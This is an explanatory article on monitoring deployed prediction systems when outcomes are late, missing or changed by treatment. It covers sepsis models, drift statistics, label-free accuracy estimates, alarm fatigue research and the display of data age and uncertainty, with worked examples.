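In the 2021 study, version 1 missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. Epic had calculated its own figures correctly, but the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

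The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already begun treatment. Kamran and colleagues found that in 85% of sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before any such sign, the model did no better than guessing, though having less data early in a hospital stay may explain part of the drop. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's, a healthcare news outlet, that other organisations had reported benefits to patients from the same model. That is possible, because the benefit also depends on how a hospital organises its response to alerts, but it doesn't show that the scores gave doctors new information.

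Version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four health systems, and its AUROC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians first seemed to suspect sepsis. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff far too many alerts.

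Treatment may also have made version 2 look more accurate than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. Sepsis rates at all four health systems stayed similar to earlier ones, which suggests this effect was small. The definition also leaves out patients with untreated sepsis, which is a case of selective labels. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) points out that TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline the study followed, doesn't require researchers to discuss how a model's predictions and the resulting treatments might affect its later performance.

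Even a carefully defined label can come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the standard Sepsis-3 definition. A model could therefore predict the label several hours ahead and still be too late to help.

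### Monitoring patients whose treatment changed the outcome

Monitoring only untreated patients can mislead a hospital, even though it avoids outcomes altered by treatment, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 10% risk of falling ill and another 100 a 40% risk. Without treatment, 50 of the 200 would fall ill, or 25%. If staff treat 80 of the high-risk patients, 120 patients remain untreated, and 18 of them fall ill, or 15%. The rate drops because staff trust the model and act on its predictions, although neither the model nor the illness has changed.

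Comparing untreated patients who have the same predicted risk solves this, because the rates in the two groups are still 10% and 40%. Feng and colleagues prove that such comparisons can reveal a change in the model's performance under either of two conditions. One is that treated patients would have fared as well without treatment as untreated patients with the same prediction. The other is that any difference between untreated patients and all patients with the same prediction stays constant over time. Nobody can check either condition directly, because both concern what would have happened to treated patients without their treatment.

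Their method is a type of CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In a simple version, software takes each untreated patient's outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well), subtracts the predicted risk and adds the result to a running total. If the predictions are right, the total tends to stay near zero. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% start falling ill 20% of the time, the total climbs by about one for every ten patients until it crosses an alarm limit.

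The researchers tested the method on past records from 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They froze the model and simulated monitoring from December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, although the monitored value had started to climb in May. They had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, but a real change was plausible. The pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs.

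Heavy reliance on a model can delay detection of changes in patients' risk. In simulations where risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, staff who trusted the model treated nearly all of them, leaving few untreated patients in whom the change could be seen. Withholding predictions for some randomly chosen patients would provide better data, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this could put those patients at risk once the model is part of normal care.

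A CUSUM can show that performance has changed, but not how accurate the model now is. Ansari and colleagues estimate the accuracy by working out how many outcomes the alerts prevented:

E = (treatment effect × share treated after launch) − (treatment effect × share treated before launch)

corrected share of right alerts = observed share − E / share of patients with an alert

In the hospital example, suppose staff gave preventive treatment to 5% of patients before the alerts and 15% afterwards. Suppose also that the treatment lowered a treated patient's risk by 30 percentage points in both periods. Then E is −0.30 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.05 = −0.03, and the corrected share is 0.20 + 0.03 / 0.15 = 40%, which is the true figure. If the hospital wrongly estimated the treatment effect at 20 points, it would get 33%. The method also assumes one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit a model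 like Epic's, which updates its scores every 15 minutes.

### What a drift test can show

While they wait for outcomes, many teams test for data drift, a change in a system's inputs. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that data drift serves as a proxy for performance when true outcomes are unavailable.

The population stability index is a common statistic for data drift. It is the sum, across bands of input values, of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share). The table shows the index for the monthly incomes of the lender's applicants.

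| Monthly income | Share at launch | Share this month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $2,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Above $4,000 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |

The total is 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This total falls between the two, and many lenders would investigate it.

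The drift may not harm the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 10% in the lowest band, 5% in the middle band and 2% in the highest, and these rates still hold. The overall default rate among applicants rises from 5.1% to 6.4%, but the model predicts this rise correctly.

Now suppose the incomes stay as they were at launch, but interest rates rise and the default rate doubles in every band. The index is zero, and the model still predicts a default rate of 5.1%, while the true rate is 10.2%.

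A drift test's result also depends on how much data it uses. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested drift detectors on satellite images. Detection generally improved with more images per test, but the size of the improvement varied with the model and the method. The paper's timings leave out the wait for enough images to arrive, which could be the longest part of the delay for a system with little traffic.

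### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's own behaviour. The simplest averages its confidence. If a model's average confidence over 100 predictions is 85%, the estimate is that 85 are right. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 85% confidence are right 85% of the time. A shift in the data can make the model miscalibrated.

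Another approach looks at disagreement between versions of a model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M that uses disagreement to detect a decline in accuracy, though not to measure it. With illustrative numbers, it works like this:

1. Train the model with a final layer that can produce many slightly different variants of its predictions.
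2. Take a random batch of 100 ordinary cases that were not part of the training data. Count how many cases each variant classifies differently from the main model, and keep the highest count.
3. Repeat this for many batches. Suppose the highest count is below 12 in 95% of them.
4. Do the same for each new batch of 100 live cases, and raise an alarm if the highest count is 12 or more.

D3M assumes that harmful shifts make the variants disagree more and that harmless ones don't. This is plausible when the new cases differ from the training data, but it fails in the interest-rate example. The applicants look the same as before, so the predictions, the confidence and the disagreement don't change, while the error doubles. Any method that uses only the inputs and the model will give the same result whether or not interest rates have risen, so no such method can work for every kind of shift.

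### How well these methods detect harmful shifts

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when it raises a model's error too far above its normal level. D3M's developers tested the method on heart disease records, everyday photographs, tissue images and hospital records, and report few false alarms on harmless shifts.

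*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a newer method for monitoring models that make predictions from a table of labelled examples without further training. CALD briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a few cases with known answers. These goals conflict when the new batch resembles the known cases, so CALD raises an alarm if the retrained model does both unusually well.

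On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. The strength of its signal depended on how harmful a shift was, not how large. Nguyen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the false alarm rate, about 6% with a 5% target and 99 calibration rounds. The limit applies only when the data haven't shifted at all, and it doesn't cover the settings behind the main results, because the researchers chose those using examples of known shifts.

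*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports how long a system took to detect shifts when monitoring classifiers that screen text for unsafe content. The system correctly detected a shift in 694 of 800 tests (87%), with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10%. Detecting paraphrased text took 28 to 35 steps for one type of classifier and 70 to 86 for another. The alarms show that the classifiers' scores changed, but don't prove that the classifiers made more mistakes.

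A longer quiet period before a shift can also lengthen the delay in detecting it. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), the new detector took about five to nine more rounds to detect a shift in synthetic data when that period was ten times as long. In tests that included deliberately corrupted photographs, all but one method kept false-alarm rates below 5%, and the other reached 10% in some settings.

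Detecting faults can be much harder in real data. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) used shuffled data to set alarm thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate. When the researchers put two real datasets back in their original order, the rate rose to between 68% and 99%, because the data were already changing over time. Thresholds based on the original order removed the false alarms but left almost no ability to detect the fault the researchers had added.

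Few teams have published tests of monitoring methods on live systems. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 contained no formal evaluation.

### Marking a figure as measured, estimated or not yet known

A team can handle late, missing and altered outcomes by giving every performance figure a status and revising it as evidence arrives:

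1. Define the outcome and when it becomes final, such as "default within 12 months". State whether it means what happens or what would have happened without the model. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) shows why this matters with a model that predicts hospital readmissions, since patients with high predicted risks tend to get more follow-up care.
2. Group cases by the date of the decision. In each group, count the final outcomes, the pending ones, those that nobody will ever see and those that someone may have changed.
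3. Mark a figure "measured" only if every case it describes has a final outcome that fits the definition. Mark it "estimated" if it depends on an assumption, and state the assumption next to it. Otherwise mark it "not yet known".
4. Keep drift results in a separate indicator. A population stability index of zero is no reason to change "not yet known" to "estimated".
5. Recalculate when outcomes arrive, but keep the old figure and its date.
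6. Compare old estimates with the final figures, and use the typical error as the margin for new estimates.

The lender's and the hospital's figures would look like this:

| Figure | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% of loans made a year ago defaulted | Measured | All 1,000 loans have reached 12 months |
| 9.0% of loans made six months ago will default | Estimated | 45 defaults so far, assuming that half appear in the first six months |
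| Default rate for this month's loans | Not yet known | No payment is due yet |
| Default rate that refused applicants would have had | Not yet known | The lender has not approved any of them at random |
| 40% of the hospital's alerts were right | Estimated | 20% observed, corrected for an assumed treatment effect |

If 82 of the loans made six months ago have defaulted by the end of their first year, the lender replaces its 9.0% estimate with 8.2%, marks it "measured" and records an error of 0.8 percentage points. After a year it will have twelve such errors, one for each month's loans. If most are below one point, it can show the next estimate as 9.0% plus or minus one percentage point. It should widen that margin when it changes the model again, because the new borrowers may default at a different pace.

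Any rule that triggers action based on a performance figure should account for whether the outcomes behind it are late, missing or changed. *SMART* (2026), a proposal for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample record that requires a new validation if a model's AUROC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence shifts by more than 10%. Successful treatment could cause both changes, so the hospital should correct for treatment before deciding whether to retrain or withdraw the model.

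## Setting alarms that operators will still answer

Nobody watches a dashboard all day, so most rules that trigger action run as alarms. Because real problems are rare, most of these alarms can be false even when the check is accurate.

Suppose the retailer checks each of its 33 regions once a day, which comes to about 1,000 checks a month, and 5 of those checks fall on a region with a real problem. The check has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. On average it catches 4.5 of the 5 problems, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 995 checks, or about 50. Staff get about 54 alarms a month, and about 8% of them are real.

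A more sensitive check would hardly help, because even if it caught all five problems, only 9% of the alarms would be real. Raising the specificity to 0.99 would cut the false alarms to about ten, and 31% of the alarms would be real.

### Waiting for a second breach

Many teams sound an alarm only when two readings in a row cross the threshold. The retailer could have its judge grade a fresh sample from the region an hour after the first breach. How much this helps depends on why the false breaches occur.

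| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breach | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| Two breaches, if every false breach is due to chance | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Two breaches, if half of the false breaches have a lasting cause | 4.1 | 26.1 | 13% |

The second row assumes that the two breaches are independent, which they often aren't. If the judge misclassifies a regional expression as a complaint, it will probably do so again an hour later.

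Requiring a second reading also lowers the check's sensitivity from 90% to 81%, because it has to catch each problem twice in a row. The alarm also comes an hour later. In a region where a bad translation of the returns policy causes 600 extra failures a day, that delay means about 25 more failed conversations.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm from 461 intensive care patients in San Francisco over 31 days. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

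One patient accounted for 45% of those 12,671 alarms. The patient's heartbeat produced a weak signal in most electrode readings, so the monitor kept undercounting beats. A second breach would have been poor evidence of an emergency, because the weak signal persisted.

In other cases, a short delay before the alarm sounded would have prevented most of the unnecessary alarms. Monitors in the cardiac unit raised 6,196 alarms about the ST segment, a part of the heart trace that can reveal a poor blood supply. Doctors look for a change that lasts at least a minute, but 91% of the alarms lasted less than that.

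Delaying alarms is riskier for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm. The monitors raised 168 true alarms for it, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, but all 12 were life-threatening. A 30-second delay would have prevented the other 156 alarms, but the alarm for each emergency would have come half a minute later.

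Drew and colleagues counted alarms without recording how staff responded to them, so their results show how heavy the burden was but not whether it made anyone miss an emergency.

### Repeated reminders in clinics

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City responded to 1.27 million reminders, such as those about vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

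Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were another 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Acceptance did not detectably vary with how many patients or visits a clinician had.

If people became numb to a reminder, acceptance should start high and then decline. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccinations, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out numbness, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

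Clinicians dismissed 88% of repeat reminders when they had dismissed the first one, and 52% when they had accepted it. A doctor who knows that a patient refuses a vaccine has good reason to dismiss the same reminder again. Nobody checked whether the dismissals were right, so the study can't show that fewer dismissals would have led to better care. It does suggest that removing repeats would raise acceptance more than reducing the caseload would.

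### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Psychologists distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, not acting while it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students, who followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge.

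The gauge showed a failure in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other gave no false alarms but caught only 8 failures.

| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
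|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

Students whose system was prone to false alarms did worse on the gauge than students with no alarm at all. They also followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. They seem to have kept checking the gauge during these silences, although silence always meant nothing was wrong. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. Misses did not reduce compliance, because students whose system was prone to misses responded to real alarms as quickly as those with the perfect system.

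Each group had only eight students, failures were far more common than in most real work, and missing one harmed nobody. The experiment is a good reason to take false alarms seriously, but it doesn't justify accepting more misses where a miss could kill someone.

Other researchers have tried to find the accuracy below which an automated aid is worse than no aid. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 comparisons and put the threshold at about 70%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 77%. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a partly different set of studies. They got 65%, with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%. Only 2 of their 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group.

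The threshold is little help with rare problems because "accuracy" here includes the times the aid correctly stayed silent. By that measure, the retailer's alarm is 95% accurate even though only 8% of its alarms are real. An alarm that never sounded would be 99.5% accurate. Rein and colleagues also found no reliable link between an aid's benefit and the share of its alarms that were real.

### Fatigue or sound judgement?

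People may ignore alarms because they are tired of them or because they have learned that most aren't worth answering. If each of the retailer's alarms takes 15 minutes to check and 8% are real, staff spend about three hours for every real problem they find. Ignoring the alarms would be reasonable if a typical problem caused less than three hours of work, but a mistake if it caused 600 failed conversations a day.

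Operators with other evidence can also judge which alarms to ignore. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft getting too close to each other. Overall, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

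Air traffic control studies also show how hard it is to measure alarm fatigue from responses alone. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route control were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it isn't independent proof that controllers were right not to respond.

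One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* found the record system's alerts ineffective and said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". Someone who has stopped relying on alerts will miss the useful ones too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review covering 48 studies of alerting, found mostly negative effects in 30 and positive effects in 14. In some studies, staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient's decline.

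Evidence from security operations centres, where analysts sort alarms about possible intrusions, is mixed. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six cases from their own centre. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. A manager who read those explanations could mistake a correct dismissal for carelessness. Moosmann and colleagues also cite Kokulu and others (2019), who argued that false alarms did not significantly affect such centres' work.

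The remedy depends on why staff ignore alarms. If they are overloaded, fewer alarms will help even if the share of real ones stays the same. If they have become numb to one alert, a new sound or wording might work. If they ignore alarms because most are false, the team has to make the alarms more accurate or include information that shows which ones deserve attention. Making staff click "acknowledge" on every alarm would only add work.

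None of these studies covers people who oversee AI agents, so the retailer should check alarms its own staff ignored to test their judgement. Suppose 80 of 1,000 alarms are real and staff ignore 700. Reviewers then investigate a random 200 of those 700. If they find about 16 real problems, or 8%, staff are ignoring real and false alarms at about the same rate. If they find only two, staff are choosing well, and the 700 ignored alarms probably include about seven real problems. The same check on earlier upgrades would have helped show whether Nokia's staff had good reason to dismiss the Optus alerts.

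### Letting software sort the alarms

Security centres receive so many alerts that they increasingly use software to close some of them. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite one centre that could link only about 0.01% of its daily alerts to real attacks. Only a few of the survey's 87 core studies tested a method in a working centre.

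A useful trial counts both the alarms the software removed and the real problems it hid. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) reports a six-month test in a live security centre, where the system cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. At that rate, it would hide about 14 of every 1,000 malicious alerts. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a system that removed 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones. Both sets of figures come from the systems' developers.

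Hospital evidence on missed events is harder to find. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital that stopped sending irrelevant drug alerts, and pharmacists' override rate then fell from 93% to 86%. Responses improved slightly, but the override rate doesn't show whether any dangerous prescriptions got through.

Language models can investigate an alert by searching a company's logs, but they may close it for bad reasons. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common ways of organising such an investigation on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. All five used the same model and missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. When their searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if an empty search proved that nothing had happened.

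Asking the model to review its own decisions added more errors than it removed. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the original five.

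The improvement is large, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Forwarding only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody would have known this in advance, but it means the test contains few attacks that resemble ordinary activity.

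Any comparison should therefore include a simple method. *CT0* (2026) reports a test in which analysts could review only a quarter of the alert groups. A model's ranking put 6.0% of the attack-related groups in that quarter, while ranking by simple counts put 42.4% there. Random selection would have put about 25% there. The model was given only alert signatures and rough counts, so it might do better with more information. Still, a team that had installed it without this comparison would have left most of the attack-related groups unreviewed.

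For now, analysts seem to use language models more as assistants than as judges. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and others, which found that analysts mainly ask the models for help understanding alerts.

### Rules for each alarm

Every alarm needs an action that someone can take when it sounds. The San Francisco monitors sounded 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which doctors do not treat. The manufacturer's default for this rhythm was a silent text message, but the hospital had changed it to an audible warning. If the retailer's staff can't say what they would do about an alarm, the figure behind it belongs on the dashboard or in a weekly report.

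Each alarm also needs a named owner on every shift and a second person who receives it if the owner doesn't respond within a set time. When an alarm goes to a shared channel, everyone can assume someone else is handling it.

The message should help the owner decide quickly. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, argue that security alarms should be meaningful and easy to interpret so that analysts can react promptly. The retailer's message could include the region, the number of failures, the sample size and links to three of the flagged conversations. After the owner accepts the alarm, the software should repeat it only if the problem gets worse or the deadline for fixing it passes.

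Thresholds may have to vary between slices. One San Francisco patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. The heart rate alarm and a second alarm for the patient's persistent irregular rhythm together produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and made the rhythm alarm silent. The retailer could likewise set a higher threshold for a region with unusually difficult questions, but should first check that the region's usual failure rate is acceptable.

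Operators should receive related alarms as a single alarm. A faulty returns policy could set off alarms in ten regions within an hour, and ten people might start looking for the same fault. Software can group alarms that start at about the same time and share a policy file or model version. The combined alarm should still list all ten regions, and a new symptom in any of them should trigger a separate alarm, because operators could otherwise miss a second fault.

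ISA-18.2, an alarm-management standard for industrial plants such as refineries, treats about 150 alarms a day per operator as probably acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It counts more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. A nurse responsible for two of the San Francisco beds would have heard about 374 a day. The retailer's 54 alarms a month are no burden, but 100 checks of the same kind would produce about 180 a day. Keeping the total under 300 wouldn't make these alarms worth answering, because 92% of them would still be false.

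A graded alarm states how likely it is to be real, so staff can decide what to check first. Suppose the retailer adds a stricter threshold that catches 3 of the 5 real problems and wrongly flags only 2 of the 995 healthy checks. It can then divide its 54 monthly alarms into two grades:

| Grade | Real | False | Message | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 3 | 2 | "About 3 in 5 of these are real" | Call the owner at once |
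| Possible | 1.5 | 48 | "About 1 in 33 of these is real" | Grade another 200 conversations and call the owner if the rate is still high |

With this arrangement, the owner gets about five immediate calls a month instead of 54, and the software still follows up on the rest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital alerts, reports that single-site studies have found tiered alerts feasible, which is modest evidence. The retailer can test its own grades by tracking what share of the alarms in each grade turn out to be real. It should update the messages when those shares change, which will happen if real problems become more or less common.

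Finally, the retailer needs a record of every alarm its software suppresses. Each entry should include the alarm, the rule that suppressed it, the person who approved the rule and the rule's expiry date. Without an expiry date, a rule written to silence alarms during one night's maintenance could still be hiding them a year later.

Someone should also investigate a random sample of the suppressed alarms. If a sample of 300 contains no real problems, the rule of three puts the share of real problems among all suppressed alarms below about 1%. A filter that suppresses 10,000 alarms a month could still be hiding 100 real problems. The daily count of suppressed alarms should itself trigger an alarm if it rises suddenly or falls to zero, because a rise may mean the filter is hiding an incident, and zero may mean the monitor has stopped working.

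## Showing age, gaps and uncertainty on the display

The person who answers one of the retailer's alarms will open the dashboard and see the same green tile as before, labelled "Failures 1.0%, updated 1 minute ago". The tile doesn't show how old the conversations are, how many the judge graded, which version of the judge graded them or how far off the figure could be, although the retailer's engineers know all of this. Experiments with radar images, bus times and news articles give some guidance on how to show this information, but none tested people who oversee AI systems.

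### Age as a number of minutes

"Updated 1 minute ago" counts from the wrong event, but it uses a good format. In one experiment, 21 students had ten seconds to pick the more recent of two weather radar images. The images showed their age in one of three formats. The first was direct age, such as "-3mins". The second was a clock face with the time since the observation shaded red. The third gave the observation time and the current time in UTC, the standard time in aviation, so students had to subtract one from the other. Each student judged 45 pairs in each format.

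| Format | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct age | 93% | 2.0 seconds |
| Clock face | 75% | 2.6 seconds |
| UTC | 74% | 3.4 seconds |

When the images were 20 to 29 minutes old, accuracy with the clock face fell to 59%, not far above guessing, because large shaded areas are hard to tell apart.

The task suited direct age, since the students only had to compare two numbers, and they had no other tasks to distract them. Pilots in an earlier study knew at the start of a flight that their radar images were 7 to 14 minutes old, but soon began to treat them as live. People can therefore stop noticing the age even when it is correct and well formatted. When data passes its age limit, the whole tile should change so that people who no longer read the age will notice.

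A single age isn't enough for a figure whose inputs have different ages. Bass and colleagues mention showing the age of any point on a radar mosaic when the user moves the cursor over it, and providing a separate map of data age. The retailer could use either for its regions. But someone who doesn't suspect that the data is old has no reason to move the cursor, so the age of the oldest input should always be visible.

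### A range instead of a single number

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing uncertainty helps people make better decisions. They asked 408 online participants to decide when to leave for a bus, up to 40 times each. Participants earned coins for time spent at an activity and at their destination, and lost coins for waiting at the stop. They saw the result after each decision, and their coins determined a bonus of one to two dollars.

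Each participant used one of ten displays. The simplest showed a single predicted arrival time. Others added an interval, a curve or a sentence giving a probability. Two were quantile dotplots, which show a forecast as a set of equally likely outcomes, one per dot. With 50 dots, each stands for a 2% chance, so people can estimate a probability by counting.

By the last decision, people shown 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people shown a single time (95% interval: 2 to 8 points). Their decisions were also more consistent. Interval plots did less well than dotplots. Sentences with a 60% or 99% probability worked nearly as well as 20 dots, but those with 85% were little better than a single time. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that one probability can't suit every decision, because someone going to an important meeting needs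 more certainty than someone meeting friends for lunch.

The retailer's manager has the same problem. Combining the judge's flags with people's reviews gave an estimated failure rate of 3.8%, with a range of about 2% to 7%. Suppose the retailer would call in extra staff if the rate were above 5%. The range includes 5% but doesn't show how likely the rate is to be above it. In a plot of 20 dots, about four would lie above 5%, a chance of roughly one in five. The range fits on the tile, and the dotplot can go on the page behind it.

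The tile could also keep the best estimate in smaller type. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four kinds of uncertainty display with and without the average marked. The mark biased people's judgements and decisions only slightly. In pilot tests by Fernandes and colleagues, showing the most likely arrival time made little difference.

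### What readers see in an error bar

Engineers often show uncertainty as error bars, thin lines above and below a point on a chart, but these can stand for different things. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of error bars in one journal's articles from 2012. The bars showed the standard error of an average in 49% of cases and the standard deviation, which describes how much individual results vary, in 42%. Another 5% had no explanation.

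Hofman and colleagues asked people to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther across ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that travelled 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. Single slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Some people saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, while others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover about 95% of single slides.

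The experiment had 2,351 participants, and the analysis included the 1,743 who passed an attention check. Those who saw confidence intervals put their chance of winning at 86% on average, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. They would also pay more for the special boulder, 80 Ice Dollars instead of 50, although its expected benefit was only 17.5. When the caption included both kinds of information, the amounts were closer, at 72 and 54.

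Training doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty also overestimated effects when a chart showed only the uncertainty of the average. Their answers were more accurate when the chart showed both kinds of uncertainty.

A manager could similarly misread the retailer's 2% to 7% range by assuming that every region's failure rate falls within it. One region could be failing far more often. The label should therefore read "all regions together", and the page behind the tile should show a range for each region.

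### Does showing uncertainty reduce trust?

The evidence on trust is mostly reassuring for managers who worry that readers will dismiss a warning that admits doubt, provided the doubt is expressed in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Participants read short texts about figures such as unemployment or migration. Some texts gave only the figure, some added a numerical range, and some added a sentence such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower".

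Across the four online experiments, giving the uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while describing it in a sentence lowered trust by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figures. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a live article. Giving the unemployment rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" made the figure seem less certain but did not detectably reduce trust in it.

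In one experiment, adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as more uncertain, so writing "Estimated failures 1.0%" on the tile would do very little to convey uncertainty. In another, halving or doubling the width of the range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. The retailer can provide a comparison by drawing the range on a scale with the 2% limit marked.

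Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, measured whether people act on a forecast, which is different from whether they trust it. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted sports results, Covid-19 deaths or other people's preferences. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser, with or without a confidence interval, and could adopt it or adjust their own prediction towards it. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the forecast at least slightly more when it came with an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant.

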